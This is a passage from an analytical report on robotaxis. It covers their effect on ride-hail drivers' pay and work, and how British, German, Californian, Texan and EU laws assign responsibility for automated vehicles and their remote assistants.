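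Pay in Los Angeles was falling long before Waymo became a competitor. Sergio Avedian told the Daily Bruin (2025) that he made about $60 an hour when he started eight years earlier and could now barely make $25. His pay fell by an average of roughly 10 per cent a year, more than twice the 4.7 per cent fall that Gridwise measured in a year with robotaxis on the streets. These figures rely on one man's recollection, but platforms had also been cutting pay in many cities without robotaxis.

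In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, 5 per cent of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless ride service in the past year, compared with about 28 per cent who had used one with a driver. The local economy may also be reducing trips per driver, independently of Waymo. People in the entertainment industry reported financial strain, so some may be taking fewer rides and others may have started driving for Uber.

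No independent study appears to have isolated the effect of robotaxis on human drivers' work yet. Researchers could compare drivers' trips inside and outside Waymo's service area before and after the company moved its boundary, although drivers can cross it. The freeway pause offers a cleaner test. If robotaxis had been taking airport and cross-city work, human drivers' pay for those trips should have risen within days of Waymo leaving the freeways, and pay for short local trips should have changed much less.

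### The complaint from Atlanta

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo began carrying passengers there in June 2025. The union has no systematic data. Liza Ramsey, who spoke for it at a city council meeting in August 2026, cited complaints and screenshots that drivers had shared in a group chat (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

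Other evidence for Atlanta is mixed. Quartz reported that trips per hour fell 5.3 per cent in robotaxi cities as a group in late 2025, which supports the complaint about waiting. But Gridwise Analytics (2026) found that hourly pay fell in only three of its five cities, and Atlanta was not among them. Uber says earnings have "stayed consistent" in Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, where its app has offered rides from both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Gridwise found a fall in Austin, however, so Uber's claim deserves some scepticism.

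The union wants to bar robotaxis from picking up passengers at Atlanta's airport and wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining. The same fee on Waymo's California rides in September would have raised about $760,000 to $1.5 million. That could train several hundred people a month at a few thousand dollars each, but it wouldn't replace the incomes of many drivers.

### Whether drivers will be there when the robotaxis stop

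The drivers who fill in for robotaxis also have to earn a living on days when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a city has 10,000 ride-hail trips on an ordinary evening and a driver needs ten to make the shift worthwhile. Without robotaxis, there is enough work for 1,000 drivers. If robotaxis take 15 per cent of the trips, there is enough for 850. In a storm that grounds the robotaxis, each of those drivers would have to complete nearly 12 trips, which is probably manageable.

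If robotaxis take half of the 10,000 trips, only 500 drivers remain. If bad weather then stops the robotaxis, 4,000 trips go unserved even if each driver completes 12, and bad weather usually increases demand.

Higher fares would bring some drivers back. Uber says 61 per cent of its drivers and couriers worldwide work fewer than 20 hours a week, so many have time to work more when fares rise. During the San Francisco blackout, human drivers were still picking people up. But former drivers who have sold their cars or let their accounts lapse can't return for one stormy evening.

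Uber presents the hybrid network as a way to meet peaks in demand "without requiring permanent overcapacity". Under its plan, though, drivers would keep the spare cars and receive nothing for being available. Many electricity markets deal with the same problem by paying power stations to be ready even when they are not generating. A city could require robotaxi companies to do something similar for drivers. In a hypothetical case, keeping 500 drivers on call for 100 hours a year at $10 an hour would cost $500,000, plus their normal fares if they drove. Such a payment would show whether the companies value human backup enough to pay for it.

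### Steady work at a depot in Nashville

Some former drivers have found work they prefer. Lyft runs a Waymo depot in Nashville, where Chauncy Thompson inspects, cleans and charges the cars. He strongly prefers this to driving for Lyft, partly because the hours are consistent. Jonathan Baines, who drove for more than ten years, misses the passengers but likes his new work more than driving. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, drew these accounts from Business Insider and noted that Lyft had arranged the interviews, so less contented workers may not have been interviewed.

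The accounts are still believable, because a depot worker doesn't have to provide a car or wait unpaid for the next customer, and has regular hours, one of the things Standing says the precariat lacks. But there are few depot jobs. A second Nashville depot, due to open in October 2026, was expected to employ about 70 people full time, half of them former ride-hail drivers.

Uber estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. By that ratio, 18 robotaxis would displace more drivers than the new depot employs. The comparison exaggerates the loss of full-time work, because most ride-hail drivers are part-time. But Uber accepts that new jobs in maintenance and remote operations are unlikely to absorb most of the affected drivers. Waymo says it could hire hundreds of people in Washington, D.C., if the city allows its service, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo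 Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

### Uber's 85 per cent

In New Jersey, an Uber lobbyist circulated draft wording, obtained by Wired, that would require human drivers to complete, for three years, at least 85 per cent of rides on any platform that also offers driverless ones. eWeek reported that, as of July 2026, the wording was not in the pending bill and had not become law.

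Uber would have little trouble complying. Robotaxis account for less than 0.5 per cent of its trips, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026). Their share could grow thirtyfold before reaching the limit. Waymo's own app has no human drivers, so it could not legally offer any rides. To provide its roughly 357,000 weekly California rides under the rule, Waymo would need about two million human-driven rides a week on the same platform.

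The obvious way for Waymo to comply with Uber's plan would be to put its cars on Uber, which is why Greg Rogers, of the think tank The Innovation Majority, called the plan "regulatory capture" in The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. Waymo instead intends to end its exclusive arrangement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028 and take bookings there through its own app (Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026)).

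Uber replies that a market with only robotaxis would give Waymo a monopoly and put drivers out of work. Both fears are reasonable, but they don't justify a quota for each platform, and neither does the need for a reserve. A stranded Waymo customer can open a different app, so if Uber has plenty of human drivers in a city, they can serve as a backup even if Waymo employs none.

A quota of rides for human drivers would give unions time. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that pressure from Uber and labour had helped delay robotaxis, but he doesn't expect Uber's support to last. His union's main demand is that drivers get the right to unionise before New Jersey expands the use of automated vehicles, which drivers called for at a rally described in Insider NJ's *SEIU 32BJ Rallies in Trenton for Rideshare Drivers*. A quota wouldn't protect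 pay or limit waiting time and account closures, so Uber could meet it with drivers who earn less every year.

Some robotaxi developers would benefit. Uber has more than 25 partners in the industry, and those without their own app would get access to Uber's customers while the law held back their strongest rival. Waymo and Tesla have more to gain from being free to sell rides directly. In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla urges New Jersey residents to oppose a separate proposal, which it says would ban its technology from the state. *Driverless cars in New Jersey* (Queally, 2026) describes a pending three-year pilot that would keep a person in the driver's seat, able to take over at any time.

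The Minneapolis council considered a similar rule, which would have made companies put a human safety monitor in every driverless car and pay at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A monitor would provide much more certain backup than a quota, since they could shut the door, talk to the police and perhaps move the car. But at $16 an hour and two trips an hour, a monitor would add $8 to the cost of each ride, and the rule would bring back the long, uneventful supervision that people do badly. The council passed the ordinance seven to six on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. Two weeks later it still had seven supporters, too few to override the veto (Mill City Hall, *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy*, 2026).

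## Laws that make a company answer for the automated vehicle

The Minneapolis council wanted to put a person back in every driverless car. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) instead requires every self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so nobody knows how well it will work, but it deals with more of the failures in the earlier cases than any American law does.

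### The company behind the car

The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in specified places and conditions. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". The government must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers".

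The company must keep the vehicle up to that standard while the authorisation lasts. It also needs a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. The Department for Transport's call for evidence on the detailed rules, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), adds that the company should be able to pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life.

An authorised vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a person in control. The regulator does not have to prove what anyone was thinking, so it need not find intent in software. The regulator can fine the company, order it to prevent similar infractions, or suspend the authorisation. It can also make the company compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance". A similar power in San Francisco could have helped the people stuck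 behind Waymo's cars, if the cars had broken a traffic law or Waymo had broken a condition of its licence.

A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information the regulator has required. Senior managers who go along with this can go to prison for up to five years. A company that openly submits a bad design commits neither offence, because these offences concern dishonesty and secrecy.

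The public may still learn little, because the Act makes it an offence for officials to pass on information obtained under their main investigative powers unless the company consents or the law authorises it. In Britain, Tesla would have had to give the regulator its crash descriptions on demand, but the regulator might not have been free to publish them.

### The user-in-charge

Some authorised features will need a person in the driving seat who can take over. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives the user immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, including offences such as speeding and dangerous driving. The user must still be sober, licensed and awake. The Department for Transport says users may watch the car's built-in screen but may not use a phone.

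The immunity also applies when the vehicle creates a danger and then returns control to the user. The user is not guilty of the resulting offence unless their own driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver. In Tempe, Uber's car handed over control 0.02 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

A planned handover begins with a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The vehicle must keep driving safely while the user prepares, and must sound a second alert when the time runs out. It must also deal safely with a user who never responds. The Act does not specify how long the user should get. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers 313 metres. Ten seconds is more than many experiments allow, but too little for the slowest participants.

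The user's immunity generally ends when the transition period ends. It also doesn't cover failing to pay tolls, leaving the car badly parked, or tampering with the equipment to use the feature where it isn't authorised.

### Journeys with nobody in charge

A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator may be the same company as the self-driving entity. The Scottish Law Commission, which helped to design the system, expected the operator's staff to respond when a vehicle crashes, breaks down or meets a problem it cannot solve, but did not think they needed to watch the road.

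The operator may hire contractors for maintenance or remote work, but it keeps ultimate legal responsibility. This avoids having to search among the developer, vendor and app for the responsible party, as Prassl's approach would otherwise require. Anyone who knowingly runs a driverless vehicle that lacks an authorised feature or a licensed operator commits an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

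### What Britain had in force by late 2026

Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). At the end of July, the government had still not responded to the evidence it collected on the detailed rules. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

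Uber and Wayve, a British developer, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, with a licensed driver in each car. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that the companies used ordinary private-hire licences, under which the driver stays legally responsible even while the software is driving. At that time, no company had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process in London. The cars still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

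The three tests below assume that the whole Act is in force.

### A user who does not respond

Asha's car is driving itself on a motorway while she watches a film on its built-in screen. The car approaches roadworks it cannot handle, so it switches off the film and gives her ten seconds to take over, but she doesn't respond.

Asha keeps her immunity for those ten seconds. The car then sounds its second alert, and if it pulls off the road and stops, she is probably not liable. If it stops in the middle lane and a van hits it, her position depends on whether stopping there broke the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user. If it did, she is still immune and the company faces sanctions. If the stop met the requirement, prosecutors can treat her like any other driver, though they would still have to prove an offence.

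The regulations that should settle this do not exist yet. Smith's complaint about minimal risk conditions therefore matters for Asha as well as for traffic, because she could be prosecuted for where the software stopped the vehicle if a rule accepts any stop in a traffic lane as safe.

The Act does help her with the burden of proof. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the possibility that the car failed to respond safely, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But if she claims that the ten seconds had not run out, she must prove it herself, and she would need the car's records to do so. The government's discussions about access to crash data have focused on insurers, but a defendant needs the same records at least as urgently.

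The van driver can be compensated without waiting for a verdict. Under a 2018 law, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the people injured and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. If Asha was legally driving, ordinary motor insurance pays the van driver, but it usually would not compensate Asha for her own injuries if she caused the crash.

Britain's rule therefore protects Asha from blame for what the software did before she had a fair chance to take over. It does less for people who miss the deadline because they are still working out what is happening. The threat of prosecution once immunity ends gives users a reason to stay alert, but it cannot help a confused person understand a road scene faster.

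### A remote assistant who gives a wrong answer

British drivers must stop when a school crossing patrol holds up a sign. Suppose a robotaxi stops for one but cannot detect whether the children have finished crossing, so it sends a remote assistant a request to proceed. The assistant approves the request too early, and the car drives past the sign without hitting anyone.

The assistant gave advice but did not control the car, so she was not its driver. The car committed a traffic infraction, and the regulator can act against the self-driving entity. The one exception is an infraction "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet its licence requirements, for which the regulator can act against the operator. If the operator followed every rule and the assistant made a mistake, the self-driving entity is still answerable. This closes the accountability gap that arises when the software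 company and the call centre blame each other.

The Department for Transport also says that remote assistance tasks "should not be safety critical". The question about the crossing patrol is plainly safety critical, as was Waymo's question about the school bus in Austin. If ministers make this a licence requirement, the company would be at fault for asking such a question, whatever the assistant replied. A strict requirement might make cars wait longer at crossings, which is reasonable when children are in the road.

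Investigators could require the company to produce the assistant for an interview, even by video from Manila. The Act covers anyone who has done paid work for the company "in whatever capacity", even if they have no other connection with Britain. She should be more willing to answer honestly because prosecutors generally cannot use her answers against her in a criminal trial, unless the charge is for something like lying to investigators.

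The Act does not give her the user-in-charge's immunity. If a child died, prosecutors could still consider gross negligence manslaughter, though an honest mistake would rarely meet that test. A remote driver like Tesla's faces more legal risk, because someone who steers and brakes is driving in any ordinary sense.

### A ride-hail driver using Level 2 assistance

Dana's Tesla turned left across an oncoming pickup. If a similar crash happened in London, the Act would give her no immunity, because her job is to watch the road and intervene, and a car that needs someone to do that cannot pass the self-driving test.

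Parliament had good reason to limit immunity in this way. A driver gets immunity because a company has shown that its car can drive without supervision and has accepted responsibility for the result. Tesla has made no such commitment for driver assistance. If Dana were also immune, nobody would have a legal duty to watch a system that Tesla says needs supervision.

The drivers in Uber and Wayve's London cars are in the same position. If the government later authorises those cars to drive themselves, the company will answer for mistakes that are the driver's responsibility today, even if the software has not changed. Elish warned about this arrangement, in which Wayve and Uber gain public experience from the trips while a private-hire driver risks prosecution. A driver who was paying attention still has a defence, because careless driving means falling below the standard of a careful and competent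 driver. She would have to make that case with whatever data the company chose or was ordered to release.

Dana's passenger, Lewis, would be much better off than in the United States, because British law requires unlimited insurance cover for injuries to other people. Dana's insurer would pay his whole claim, and she would owe him nothing. She could still lose her licence, her car and her Uber account.

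At Level 2, the Act mainly helps by stopping companies from misleading drivers. From 7 January 2027, they may not use words such as "self-driving" or "autonomous" in British marketing for a car that the government has not listed or authorised as able to drive itself. A further offence covers any wording likely to make people think such a car can drive itself. More accurate marketing should reduce overtrust among new buyers, but it should do less for a driver who has learned to trust the software over 2,000 trips.

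### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021, Germany changed its traffic law to require that a driverless vehicle have a "technical supervisor", a remote worker who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The implementing ordinance of 2022 required supervisors to have an engineering or technical qualification, a much higher standard than a driving licence. This could be expensive for a robotaxi company, and an engineering degree may not help supervisors judge whether a school bus is loading.

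German law is also more specific than SAE about where a vehicle should stop. A minimal risk condition means stopping in the safest place possible with hazard lights on. If a supervisor's manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must reject it and stop safely. As in Austin, that protection works only if the vehicle can recognise the danger.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet company, is liable to crash victims without proof of fault, up to a legal limit. The keeper must also buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor. Britain's Act does not mention such insurance, although the government says a policy may need to cover remote intervention.

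Germany introduced separate rules for remote driving on 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial. They treat the person steering from a distance as the driver. If Tesla's Houston crash had happened in Germany, the worker who hit the tree stump would have had a driver's duties. The vehicle's keeper would still be liable to anyone injured, but the police could pursue the worker.

At Level 3, too, German law treats the user as the vehicle's driver, even though they are allowed to turn their attention away from the road. Britain's separate category of user-in-charge is clearer because it avoids classing someone who may be watching a film as the driver.

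### California and Texas

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has allowed officers to send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine. It mainly gives the DMV evidence for restricting or suspending a permit, which a large company has more reason to fear than a traffic ticket.

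California also addresses the failures seen in the San Francisco blackout. Companies must give emergency crews a way to speak to remote staff, and the DMV's 2026 regulations require an answer within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. When officials declare an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The regulations also set training and qualification requirements for remote drivers and assistants.

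These rules make it much clearer whom an officer should call, but the street may still be blocked after the call. An assistant can answer the phone in 20 seconds and still be unable to move a car boxed in by four others. On the Fourth of July, three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck near the Presidio.

Texas had been far more permissive, but a 2025 statute gave its motor vehicle department power to authorise and suspend driverless services, with effect from 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the rules require licensing and emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked first responders. Companies must also state that their vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition. As with Arizona's similar 2018 rule, the value of this statement depends on whether officials test the companies' claims.

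Texas could already ticket the owner of the driving system when a Waymo passed a school bus, but a ticket does not require the company to reword the question its human assistant received.

### Markey's proposed federal law

Congress has not passed a law on remote assistance. On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey said he would soon introduce a bill to set standards for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need and how long the connection delay may be. The bill would also require companies to report on their use of remote staff. Markey separately asked NHTSA to investigate.

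The reporting requirement would do the most good, because it could show how often remote staff step in. Rules on location and licences would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin. The announcement also does not cover how many assistants a fleet needs when hundreds of its cars need help at once. A bill should cover this, because it was the main lesson of the San Francisco blackout.

### Europe's new product liability rules

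The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not careless, for injuries caused by their defective products. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the previous directive, from 1985. The revised directive defines software as a product, however the customer receives it.

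A carmaker can also be liable after the sale for a harmful update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Remote assistance might count as one of these. If it does, a victim could argue that a bad answer from a remote assistant made the whole vehicle defective, but no court has decided this.

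Injured people must still prove their injury, the defect and the link between them. The directive makes the last two easier in several situations:

- If the company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
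- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but they would still have helped someone like Lewis, whose main difficulty in suing Tesla was the cost of getting and interpreting the car's data.

The directive also makes a manufacturer owe a victim full compensation even if somebody else was partly to blame. In the Benavides case, Tesla owed a third of the $129 million in compensation. Under the directive, it would have owed the families all of it and could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. It would not have faced the $200 million in punitive damages under the directive, so its total bill would have been lower.

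Dana would benefit less. If she was hurt, she could claim for her injuries, though a court could reduce the amount for her own carelessness. The directive excludes damage to the defective product, so she could not use it to claim for the Tesla. It also does not cover wages she lost only because Uber closed her account. Britain is no longer in the EU and still relies on its 1987 consumer protection law for claims like these.

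### The gaps each law closes

| Rule | Gap it closes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| British self-driving entity | Software breaks a traffic law and nobody answers | The regulator decides whether to act |
| British user-in-charge immunity | A person takes the blame for the software's driving | Users who miss the takeover deadline |
| British licensed operator | No company has to help a stranded car | Staffing levels and working conditions |
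| German technical supervisor | Remote workers lack qualifications or insurance | A vehicle may accept bad advice it cannot check |
| Californian notices and response times | Police and firefighters have nobody to contact | Notices carry no automatic fine |
| Texan authorisation | Driverless services start without state approval | Officials may not test companies' claims |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Victims cannot prove what went wrong in the software | Drivers who lose work but suffer no injury |

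### Cost and delay

Firm duties would cost companies money. In the earlier blackout example, 1,000 cars sent 8,000 one-minute requests an hour to 70 assistants. Keeping up would take at least 134 assistants, 64 more than the company had. Employing the extra 64 around the clock at £25 an hour would cost about £14 million a year, or £14,000 per car. Paying them £5 an hour to be on call would cost £2.8 million a year. A large company could afford that, but a new one with 50 cars might struggle to maintain any reserve. Regulators could let small operators share an emergency pool, provided that one blackout would not overwhelm them all at once.

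The Department for Transport is aware of the problem for newcomers and suggests that a company could prove its financial standing with insurance or an overdraft instead of cash reserves. That is sensible for paying fines, but an overdraft is poor security for years of software updates if the company fails.

Britain's approach has also been slow. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the full system may take more than three years to arrive. The Act is not the only cause of the delay. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, also blames technical problems and infighting at Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Transport for London must consent before the government can issue a passenger permit for the city, and the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that Transport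 for London had set no date for publishing its guidance.

If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to avoidable deaths, though few at first. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving 50,000 miles each would cover 50 million miles a year. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles, so a fleet that never killed anyone would save about one life every four years. With 100,000 cars, it would save 25 lives a year. A careful start would therefore lead to few additional deaths, but the objection to delay becomes serious if temporary restrictions prevent a safe service from growing.

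### A company that pays and then punishes the worker

All these laws deal mainly with the company's duties to the public, and much less with how it may treat its staff afterwards. A British operator could pay a fine for passing the crossing patrol and still dismiss the assistant involved. The protection for her interview answers covers criminal trials but not her employer's disciplinary meeting.

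She might even have to repay damages that the company or its insurer has paid. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer, whose insurer was behind the claim, to recover damages from a lorry driver who had carelessly injured his own father. British insurers later agreed not to pursue employees unless there was collusion or deliberate misconduct, but that agreement may not protect a self-employed contractor. The government could require the operator's insurance to cover everyone who works on a journey, as Germany requires for supervisors.

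Employment law may help her contest a dismissal, and the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human decision before a platform closes a worker's account. Neither makes the company fix the cause of the mistake. The Department for Transport has asked whether to regulate remote workers' hours, their conditions and the number of vehicles each may support, but it had not published its response by the end of July.

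British aviation rules generally stop an airline from punishing staff for mistakes they report, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. An automated vehicle operator's licence could include the same protection for remote assistants. It could also require the company to tell the regulator what it changed after a serious error, including any changes to the wording of the question, the quality of the image or the length of the shift.
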